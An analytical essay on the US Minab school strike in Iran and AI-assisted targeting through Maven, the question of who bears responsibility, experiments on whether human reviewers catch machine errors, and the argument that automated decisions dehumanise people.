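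Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission found the US had "intentionally targeted a school building" and rejected the idea that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had gone astray. The mission concluded that US forces aimed at that building, but it did not conclude that they knew it was a school. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the mission as describing the US as "acting recklessly" while aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. The mission thought this went beyond negligence.

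If accurate, CNN's report about the warnings strongly supports the finding, because an officer who approves a target despite such a warning knows that the record may be wrong. Whether recklessness is enough to convict anyone is disputed. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians, but the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply.

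Unlike the Pentagon officials, the mission says that the US relied on intelligence, which it failed to verify, that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. That is a different reason for a strike from an old label on a fixed target, and staff would check it differently. Both may have played a part, and the Pentagon's files should show whether they did.

### An inquiry that nobody outside can read

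By 11 March, The New York Times (2026) was reporting that a preliminary military investigation had found the US responsible. An Air Force general from outside CENTCOM then led a fuller inquiry and submitted the results in April, and CENTCOM has held them since.

Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that the Pentagon also did not order the usual last stage of its damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency examines all the relevant images and intelligence. An American official told CNN that the separate inquiry replaced this stage. CNN's sources disputed that and suspected that leaders wanted to avoid an embarrassing result. A year earlier, the agency had found that US strikes had not destroyed Iran's nuclear programme, although President Trump had claimed they had. The agency's director later lost his job.

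CENTCOM allowed only a handful of officers to see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators. This secrecy did practical harm, because commanders who were still bombing Iran could have used that information to avoid the same mistake. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publishing the findings until after the November midterm elections. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Trump has said he doubts that anyone will ever be able to say what happened.

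### More AI to check the AI

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already found some anomalies. But Maven still can't correct the official databases, so an error it finds may remain there for the next user.

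Whether such checks help depends on how often they wrongly flag military targets as civilian. In a made-up example, 20 of 1,000 proposed targets have become civilian sites. A program that searches maps and websites finds 18 of them and wrongly flags 49 (5 per cent) of the other 980. Analysts then have 67 sites to examine. If each takes an hour, ten people could finish in a day, but the two civilian sites the program missed would remain on the list.

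A warning that gives only the age of a record is much less useful. If half the 1,000 records are old, including those of all 20 civilian sites, analysts get 500 warnings, and 96 per cent of them concern real military targets. Commanders in a hurry will be tempted to override them all. This may be roughly what happened in February, since much of the intelligence behind the first targets in Iran was reportedly more than ten years old. That would help explain the decision to ignore the warnings, but it would not justify it, because the commanders could have postponed strikes on fixed sites that nobody had checked.

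The new checks may also lead staff to look less carefully for stale data themselves, a risk that officials cited by Bloomberg described. Before the strike, staff wrongly believed that Maven would catch such data. Now that it sometimes does, they have a better reason to rely on it.

### Maven's early use in Somalia

In *Maven's dawn*, a study for Airwars in partnership with The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia increased with Maven's introduction, and found no evidence that the technology reduced it. The study examined an argument often made by supporters of military AI, that it will spare civilians by making strikes more precise. Somalia was one of the first wars in which the US tried the technology. The military brought Maven to Baledogle, a Somali airbase, in December 2017, after training its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country.

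An increase of this kind cannot show that Maven caused it. The number of strikes that used its models is classified, so outsiders cannot compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not. Trump had also loosened the limits on strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, and the air campaign grew. If 20 strikes kill 10 civilians in one period and 40 strikes kill 20 in the next, deaths have doubled although the average per strike has not changed. Even a rise in deaths per strike might come from looser rules about whom to attack.

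The finding is stronger evidence against the claim that AI had already made American strikes safer. Those who make that claim have access to the classified records and could publish the comparison. Maven might also have reduced the harm from each strike while making more strikes possible, in which case civilians as a whole would be no safer.

Shabibi also describes an attack in which Maven's part is clearer. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the software detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Even if he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but it could not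 determine who was inside or why they were there.

### Who could have answered for Minab

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument about a responsibility gap in *Killer Robots*, a 2007 article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*. He holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can take responsibility for the deaths it causes. He considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine could be held responsible when a fully autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The programmers may have warned of the weapon's limits, and they cannot predict everything a truly autonomous machine will do. The officer sent the weapon into battle but did not control its choice of target, so blaming her for that choice would be unfair. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that none of them can properly be held responsible,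 so using such weapons would be wrong.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) by comparing weapons to bridges and medicines, for which society sets a tolerated failure rate. If a weapon fails more often than the tolerated rate, the people who designed, approved or misused it are to blame. If it stays within a reasonable rate, a particular death may be nobody's fault, and Simpson and Müller do not think this is unjust in itself. Marcus Schulzke had argued in 2013 that armies already share responsibility along the chain of command, and can do the same for autonomous weapons.

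Critics often claim that AI in targeting, in systems like Maven, already leaves nobody responsible. The Minab strike tests that claim, which is looser than Sparrow's. It cannot settle the dispute over Sparrow's argument, which is about weapons that choose targets themselves.

Senior commanders had the most control. If CNN's sources are right, they knew that the records were old and approved the targets anyway. They could have ordered vetting, asked for a current picture or postponed the strike, since the target was a building and could not move. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that haste is harder to excuse for planned targets in a war launched by choice. Karen Gibson, a retired general and former CENTCOM intelligence director, told a panel in March that a commander, not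 a machine or a software engineer, will ultimately bear responsibility.

The analyst who wrote the 2019 remark noticed the problem, recorded it and reportedly told one other person. The analyst could have pressed harder for a correction, but could not have known that the US would attack seven years later. The staff who later reviewed the building and left the label unchanged have more to explain. Punishing the analyst would make a moral crumple zone of the person who did most to catch the mistake.

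Palantir did not supply the false record, and people familiar with its contracts say the government is mainly responsible for the data. But the company employs former senior officers inside CENTCOM's headquarters, so it was well placed to learn that some users expected Maven to catch errors. It could have corrected that expectation or built the check that it added after the strike. Its responsibility depends on whether it knew what those users expected, which nobody outside the company has established.

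The government had known since at least 2020 that its database was weak. It let the replacement fall behind schedule, cut the civilian-harm teams and set the timetable for the war. International law makes a state responsible for what its armed forces do, so the US could admit the strike and compensate the families without first proving that any individual committed a crime.

Several people and bodies could therefore have prevented the strike, and there was no gap of the kind Sparrow describes. The difficulty is closer to what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that each can blame somebody else. An investigator can address this by establishing what each of them knew. The Pentagon appears to have done much of that work already but has not released its findings.

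Hudson, writing for Foreign Policy in Focus, describes the "error budget" that software engineers use, under which a service that fails more than an agreed amount gets no new releases until they understand the problem. In March, with the Minab inquiry still open, the Pentagon did the opposite, making Maven an official programme with secure funding and pushing every branch of the military to adopt it by September.

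### Limits set by the maker of a model

Maven also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Military Times says that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes, while Albergotti says that it scanned and summarised documents. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive part in choosing the targets. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

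Early in 2026, before the war, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose and responded by labelling the company a risk to its supply chain. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* compares the dispute with Google's departure from Project Maven.

The Pentagon can fairly object that voters did not elect Anthropic to decide how the country's forces fight. But a company knows where its model is unreliable and does not have to sell it for every purpose. A refusal may not change much when a competitor is willing to do the work, as Palantir was after Google left.

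Neither of Anthropic's limits would have protected the school. The strike did not involve surveillance of Americans, and officers approved the target, so the weapon was not fully autonomous. A limit that covered Minab would have had to require that someone check a site within a set period before a strike. Anthropic could have asked for such a term, but it would have needed the Pentagon's records to check compliance.

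## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Civil and military authorities both propose having a person check a machine's output for mistakes. European law gives people a right to human intervention and requires overseers for high-risk systems, and armed forces point to the officer who approves each strike. Human review failed at Minab, but one failure doesn't show how often reviewers succeed. Researchers have tried to measure this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they accept it.

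Besides automation bias, reviewers may fail through algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than their own judgement. An averse reviewer catches more of the machine's errors but also overturns more of its correct decisions.

### What review does to the error rate

Let

- *e* be the machine's error rate;
- *c* be the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects;
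- *w* be the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

Then

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Suppose a machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the reviewer catches 30 per cent of its errors and wrongly overturns 2 per cent of its correct outputs. Of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong. The reviewer corrects 30 of these and leaves 70, but also overturns 18 of the 900 correct ones. That makes 88 errors, so review cuts the error rate only from 10 per cent to 8.8 per cent.

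| Machine's error rate (*e*) | Errors caught (*c*) | Correct outputs overturned (*w*) | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 2% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 30% | 5% | 11.5% |
| 10% | 80% | 2% | 3.8% |
| 2% | 30% | 2% | 3.4% |

Review reduces the number of errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overturns, and *w* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. If the machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. If the machine is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely to do so.

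Accurate machines may also make reviewers less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Lyell and Coiera's review of earlier experiments, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If so, *c* tends to fall as *e* falls.

The formula counts all errors equally, which is often wrong. Suppose software marks 1,000 people as fighters, 100 of them mistakenly, and a cautious reviewer removes 60 of the civilians and 90 of the real fighters. Errors rise from 100 to 130, because 40 civilians are still marked and 90 fighters are missed, but 60 civilians are no longer marked as fighters. The legal presumption of civilian status supports this reviewer's caution. Overturning a correct output is far worse when the machine has recognised a civilian than when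 it has recognised a fighter. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

### Doctors with advice from language models

Some of the most detailed recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin disease. The physicians answered first alone and then again after seeing an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, with 110 answers changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

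The results look less favourable if the physicians are treated as CORA's reviewers. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases, or 12.5 per cent. The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those cases, so *c* was about 34 per cent. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases that CORA got right, so *w* was about 10 per cent. Their final error rate was 17.4 per cent, so although CORA had greatly improved their answers, they would have made fewer errors by copying it every time.

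In all 31 cases where a physician caught CORA's error, the physician had chosen the right answer before seeing the advice. In 17 other cases, the physician started with the right answer but switched to a wrong one. In the remaining 44, the physician was wrong from the start and did not find the right answer after seeing the advice.

CORA's citations helped when its answer was right and did harm when it was wrong. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether each cited source supported the answer. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The difference is too large to ignore, although the numbers are small and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may therefore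 have read its sources generously.

Other trials also give little reason to expect a doctor working with a machine to outperform the machine alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of medical advice from language models, summarises several. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In another, on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone.

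### Soldiers and cadets

The largest recent experiments on military personnel found algorithm aversion instead of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, for which researchers built a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. A Carnegie Endowment article (2026) by one of the researchers, on what appears to be the same study, adds that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, but that more detailed information removed the difference.

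This is good evidence against the fear that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests, although the Carnegie article warns that it comes from a single study. But the experiments compared trust in a machine with trust in people, so someone who trusts both too much shows no automation bias on this measure. Trusting people too much can matter too, since people had created the false record at Minab. Willingness to approve strikes also differs from skill at spotting the wrong ones, because a reviewer who refuses more strikes of every kind raises both *w* and *c*. If extra detail makes people accept the machine's advice more readily, that is an improvement only when the advice is right.

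Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The task came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. An algorithm or a human analyst then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change theirs.

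The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to trust mistaken advice from the machine, according to Defense One (2026), and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI. Their training may explain the difference, but cadets also differ from civilians in many other ways, and fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey.

In the original survey, people with a little background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after an algorithm's suggestion. They did so 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures include switches to the correct answer, so they measure reliance on the algorithm, not error. Horowitz and Kahn also found that, among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected a mistake instead of creating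 one rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as background in AI increased.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers in Australia video clips of a person who produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and asked them to shoot or hold fire. Some clips carried a label of the kind an image-recognition system would produce, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no significant difference to the trainees' decisions. The researchers then blurred the footage for a second group, expecting people to rely on the labels more, and again found no significant effect. Only 27 people took part in that round, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

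Trainees who ignored the labels avoided the machine's errors but still made their own. In clear footage, the researchers' model gives a 94 per cent chance of a correct decision about someone in military clothing with a rifle, but only 32 per cent if the same person holds an oddly shaped camera, one of the harmless objects. About two in three participants would therefore have shot the person with the camera. A machine that recognises cameras could prevent this mistake, but only if soldiers trust its labels. Many of the trainees said they stopped trusting the labels as soon as they noticed one mistake.

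### Hiring, lending and judging teachers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would filter out a machine's discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under a time limit and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals were paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

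About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, but this group followed the generic model as readily as the second group followed the fair one.

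Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

These professionals, however, often went against the model's advice. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. Reviewers can frequently ignore a model's advice without removing its bias, because they have to ignore it in the cases where the bias affects the advice.

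In earlier Dutch experiments, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked participants to judge teachers with the help of a performance prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Participants deferred no more to an algorithm than to a human expert. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

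Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and did not find this selective acceptance. They suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently become public, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but an experiment done so soon afterwards cannot show how long the effect lasts. Gaudeul and colleagues also found little sign that advice strengthens people's prejudices. In their study, professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without a model.

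### What helps reviewers and what doesn't

Independent information probably matters most for catching errors. The physicians who caught CORA's errors already knew the answer, and most of them kept to it when the sources did not support the machine's answer. Sources chosen by the machine are a poor substitute, since the search that produced a wrong answer may also find documents that seem to confirm it. The reviewers at Minab had a similar problem because they all relied on the same record.

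The evidence on time pressure is fairly weak. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers after an algorithm's advice about 3.5 percentage points more often when the task was harder. But the harder task had both a shorter time limit and a less visible aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Israeli officers described checks of 20 seconds for Lavender, though Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of this were probably wrong. A check that short leaves hardly any time to look for evidence that the machine is wrong.

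Many people recommend that reviewers judge a case before seeing the machine's answer, so that they have a view of their own to compare with it. This order also made it possible to identify the physicians whose initial judgment was better than CORA's. It has not yet proved better than showing the machine's answer first. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which doctors received the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own, and both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources. Reviewers who judge every case first also do most of the work that the machine was supposed to save.

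Reviewers need the authority to reject a machine's recommendations, but having it doesn't ensure that they use it well. The professionals in the European experiment were free to reject every recommendation, and the generic model still changed whom they chose. In later interviews, 13 of the participants described limits on that freedom at work. They put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system. The EDPS (2025), which supervises EU institutions' use of personal data, lists three mistaken assumptions about such overseers: that they know what to do, can do it and have appropriate intentions.

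Warnings and explanations have done little to help reviewers catch machine errors. The warning about discrimination did not make professionals follow the generic model less, although they could also see how each characteristic affected its grades. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which biased advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not fix the problem. In another study, explanations made physicians agree with the machine more often, even though the explanations contained errors.

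### How far a laboratory resembles an office or a war

Machine errors are more common in experiments than in ordinary use. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, about half the suggestions were wrong, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. An official whose system has been right 50 times in a row has much less reason to doubt it, so experimental results may overstate how many errors that official would catch.

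Participants also make few decisions and know that nothing serious will follow. The West Point survey took about 12 minutes and earned cadets a bonus of 0.1 per cent of their course marks. The Australian clips lasted about 20 seconds each, and some trainees said they felt no urgency. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out that real battles can last for hours and that tired people make worse decisions. These experiments also did not include a commander demanding more targets, like those the officer B. described in Gaza, or a manager with thousands of applications to clear.

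In other ways, real reviewers may catch more errors than the participants did. Real stakes may make people more careful, as the Israeli participants were when more civilians were at risk. A real reviewer can also phone the applicant or ask for a new satellite picture, whereas most participants could only look at what was on the screen. The experiments therefore can't give a value of *c* for any particular agency or army, but they do show that reviewers miss many errors even when they are rested, under no threat and free to disagree.

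### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies, many of which let a government use a risky algorithm if a person oversees it. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect, so the requirement creates a false sense of security and makes faulty systems look legitimate. He argues that it also shifts blame from the officials who chose the system, and the company that built it, to the employee who approved its output, who becomes a "moral crumple zone".

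Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence, before adopting it, that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have a say. An agency could get part of this evidence by mixing files with known errors into its reviewers' normal work and counting how many they find. It should also count the correct decisions they overturn. Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot was a similar test, but of the model rather than its reviewers.

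The experiments support Green's argument against assuming that review works, and they show that the presence of a reviewer doesn't prove a system is safe. They don't show that review can never work, since West Point cadets did much better than the public and physicians nearly always resisted wrong answers that lacked support.

The main reply to Green is that review has purposes besides accuracy. In *Better together*, Corrêa (2025) identifies accountability as one of them, because oversight assigns responsibility to natural persons. Review can also give the person affected a hearing. That person may know facts that are not in the file, and Uber's largely symbolic reviews gave drivers no chance to supply them. A hearing can therefore uncover errors that no participant in these experiments could have found, and it lets people state their case even if the decision stays the same.

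This reply justifies a reviewer who can listen and change the result, but not one who merely signs. Green objects to naming an employee as responsible for errors she had no chance of seeing. In targeting, the argument about hearings does not apply, because the person on the list cannot speak to the officer reviewing it. The argument about responsibility still applies, but holding the officer responsible is fair only if the army gave her the time and information to find the mistake.

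## The argument that automated decisions dehumanise people

The argument that automated decisions dehumanise people concerns how a decision is made, whatever its result, so it would still apply if machines made fewer mistakes and better data reduced bias. *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) borrows the ICRC's distinction between objections that depend on what the technology can do and ethical objections that don't. The dehumanisation argument is an ethical objection, and it usually appeals to human dignity, the equal worth of every person.

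### The argument in steps

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system represents a person by a few measurements, such as an income and a number of unpaid debts, or a heat signature and a way of moving.
2. Its decision responds only to those measurements.
3. Nobody considers the person as someone with reasons and a life of their own before the decision takes effect.
4. Anyone who makes a serious decision about a person owes them that consideration.
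5. The decision therefore wrongs the person, even if its outcome is correct.

An investigator could check whether a particular system fits steps 1 to 3. Step 4 is a moral premise, and most of the dispute is about it. Suppose a lender automatically refuses a man a loan, using a model, and he would have failed to repay it. According to the argument, he still has grounds for complaint, because nobody asked why he had missed payments before or what had changed since.

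Step 3 can be true even when a person takes part in the decision, as in the 20-second checks that the Israeli officer B. described. The argument is therefore an objection to hasty human approval as well as to full automation.

### From killing by machine to civil life

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made this argument to governments in a 2013 report. He asked whether letting machines decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong, even if they obeyed the law of war and saved lives on average. If so, he wrote, nothing else could justify using them. In his view, a human being has to make the decision and take responsibility for each death, which machines cannot do because they "lack morality and mortality". He pointed out that legal systems avoid trying people in their absence because important decisions call for contact between persons.

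Heyns drew on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who had argued that any killing without a human decision is arbitrary. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey sets out Asaro's reasoning in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019). The rules of war, unlike the rules of chess, need interpretation. To decide whether a civilian has joined the fighting, for instance, a soldier must judge what harm the person's actions did, how directly they caused it and whether the person meant to help one side. Asaro concludes that the law assumes a human will weigh the evidence. His argument concerns the attacker's failure to do this, and in later work Heyns added that the victim loses any chance of appealing to the attacker's humanity.

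Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons conflict with dignity because they cannot value a life, lack the compassion that restrains soldiers, and treat people as data points. It adds that developers reduce possible targets to data long before an attack, so nobody considers the individual during development or at the moment of killing.

Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022) puts exam grades, loans, welfare and policing on a single scale of harm, with autonomous weapons at the severe end. The campaign's demand for a ban on weapons that target people, in *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation*, rests partly on this idea. Unlike the argument above, the campaign's definition of digital dehumanisation covers only decisions that harm the person. The argument implies that a bank wrongs a woman even when its model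 approves her loan, since it reduced her to the same kinds of data as the people it refused. That is hard to believe, and the campaign's definition avoids it. The definition still covers a justified refusal, because the refusal harms the applicant.

Writers on civil uses more often say that people should be judged as individuals. This objection does not depend on one group faring worse than another. Narayanan (2026), in *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?*, argues that discrimination is too narrow a concept to cover the harms of automated decisions, and that critics should examine the organisations that use them.

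### Three separate claims

Writers on dehumanisation often run together three claims:

- The decision wrongs the person it is about.
- The people who use the system grow callous.
- The public accepts more harm.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. A weapon that selects its own targets has no operator at the moment of firing who could grow callous, but using it may still wrong the person it kills. A drone pilot may grow callous even when a human makes every decision. Voters may tolerate more deaths simply because none of their own soldiers are at risk.

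The claims also need different evidence. Whether a decision wrongs someone is a moral question, so surveys cannot settle it and can only show how many people share the intuition behind the argument. The person's own feelings do not settle it either, since a man killed in his sleep by a missile may be wronged without feeling anything, and an applicant may feel demeaned by a fair process. The claims about callousness and public tolerance are factual, so experiments could show that either is false.

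### Shells, forms and exam scripts

Artillery crews fire at map coordinates and may never learn whom they have killed. A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it. Heyns replied that the lack of a human decision was among the reasons for banning landmines, but no treaty bans artillery. A defender of the argument can say that a gunner at least has a reason for choosing when and where to fire. Autonomous weapons then differ from artillery in degree. A commander who releases one at a column of tanks leaves little more undecided about who will be hit than a gunner does, while sending it to search a town for several hours leaves the choice of victims almost entirely open.

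Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons offend against dignity, but that other weapons do too. She seems to be right, because most modern warfare would not meet a requirement that soldiers consider every enemy as an individual before they fire.

Offices relied on forms long before they had computers, and the assessor who entered "none" for an amputee's foot problems was human. Impersonal treatment can even be respectful. Examiners mark scripts without names so that a candidate's family or reputation cannot affect the mark, and hardly anyone thinks this dehumanises her. But the script is her own work. A lender that scores her by how people at similar addresses have behaved is judging her by other people's conduct. The argument is therefore stronger against judging people by their resemblance to others than against ignoring most of their lives.

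Some applicants may prefer a machine. Someone who expects an interviewer to dislike her accent, for example, has good reason to want a fixed rule. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2018 American experiment in which people judged humans and algorithms similarly on mechanical tasks such as scheduling work, and associated algorithms with efficiency and objectivity. On average, they thought algorithms less fair at hiring and evaluating work, but a minority might still choose the machine. If an applicant is offered a human decision and freely declines it, it is hard to see how the lender or employer violates her dignity. So in civil life the argument supports a right to a human decision, which people could waive, better than it supports a complete ban on automated decisions.

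### What a human decider adds

People also dehumanise each other without automation. Dutch officials searched benefit records by nationality without using a model, and soldiers have carried out massacres with rifles. Human Rights Watch concedes that soldiers and police officers violate rights, sometimes egregiously, but replies that people can also respect rights and machines cannot. Heyns similarly argued that soldiers are capable of depravity but also of mercy, whereas a machine built to meet the legal minimum will never exceed it. Wilson (2025) adds in *AI, war and (in)humanity* that moral judgement requires emotions, which critics blame for erratic behaviour.

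As a prediction about results, the reply depends on whether soldiers show mercy more often than cruelty, and B. had more trust in Lavender than in a grieving soldier. The reply is stronger as a claim about whether the victim is wronged. A soldier who kills out of hatred wrongs his victim, but that doesn't show that a machine would not wrong the person it kills.

It is also hard to say what people killed in an attack gain from having a human choose them as targets. If two soldiers die instantly in identical explosions, one chosen by an officer and the other by software, neither ever knows the difference. A defender of the argument can answer that people can be wronged without knowing it, and that a court wrongs a guilty man if it convicts him without a trial, even though the verdict is right. But a trial lets the accused speak, and a human attacker rarely gives the target that chance, so the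 comparison supports the argument less than it seems to.

The objection is harder to answer when lives are at stake whichever option is chosen. Suppose human crews would kill ten civilians in a series of attacks and autonomous weapons would kill six. Insisting on human crews would then mean accepting four more deaths so that a person makes each decision. Heyns's position implies that this is justified, but the civilians in the area could reasonably disagree. Sharkey suggests a partial solution in which the machine's information goes to a human commander. An army could then keep much of the precision without handing over the decision. This doesn't work when a human would be too slow, as in missile defence, although the targets there are missiles, not people.

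### Whether dignity is too vague

Sharkey illustrates how little people agree on the meaning of "dignity" with the example of abortion and euthanasia, whose supporters and opponents both appeal to it. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whose criticism she discusses, limits dignity to a short list of individual rights, including the right not to suffer severe humiliation. He accepts that autonomous weapons could violate civilians' dignity by causing intense dread, but says missiles and drones under human control could do the same. He denies that a machine's decision is demeaning in itself.

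Sharkey therefore advises campaigners to use dignity as one argument among several. She is more convinced by the argument that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* instead argues for putting human dignity first, as its subtitle says. A ban based on error rates loses its justification if the weapons improve, but one based on dignity may not persuade a government that understands the word differently.

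The argument does not need the word "dignity", since step 4 refers only to consideration. But someone has to decide how much consideration is enough. Courts can do this in civil cases, as the Amsterdam judges did when they found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic role, but no court examines a list of military targets before the strikes.

### A refused loan and a killing

The argument that automated decisions dehumanise people is, in one respect, much stronger against automated killing than against automated lending. A lender that automatically refuses an applicant can undo most of the wrong by giving her a proper hearing afterwards. Someone killed in an attack cannot be given a hearing afterwards, so any consideration they get has to come before the attack.

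In another respect, the argument is weaker in war. A lender claims to judge whether a particular applicant will repay, so the applicant can reasonably expect it to consider her own circumstances. The law of war generally lets soldiers kill enemy fighters because of the side they fight on, whatever their reasons or character. A fighter has little ground to complain that a machine shot him without any information about his life, since a human gunner would have had none either. Stop Killer Robots' single scale reflects how severe the harm is, but not this difference in what the decider owes the person.

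The argument is strongest where a mistake can kill and whoever decides already has a duty to consider the person individually. An attacker has this duty when someone's status is in doubt, as with a civilian who has a militant's old phone, and must weigh the evidence about that particular person. Police have a similar duty because they may kill only as a last resort to protect life, and Human Rights Watch expects police forces, as well as armies, to use autonomous weapons. An officer has to judge whether the person is really a threat and whether talking might calm them, which a weapon that matches people against a target profile cannot do.

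### How people feel about being judged by a machine

For *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues interviewed 19 people in a British city about 15 invented cases each. The cases concerned loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts, and all ended badly for the person affected. The title comes from a participant who objected that the system ignored a man's actual ability. Another complained that there was "no sense of negotiation". But some accepted a refusal that followed from the person's own conduct, such as existing debts, and one thought a decision could be "statistically fair" if its predictions were accurate.

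The researchers then ran two online surveys. In one, 325 people each saw a single style of explanation or none, and the style generally made little difference to how just the decisions seemed. In the other, 65 people compared four explanations of similar refusals. They consistently rated an explanation that described a similar past customer below one that stated what would have changed the result. This preference fits the objection to judging people by their resemblance to others.

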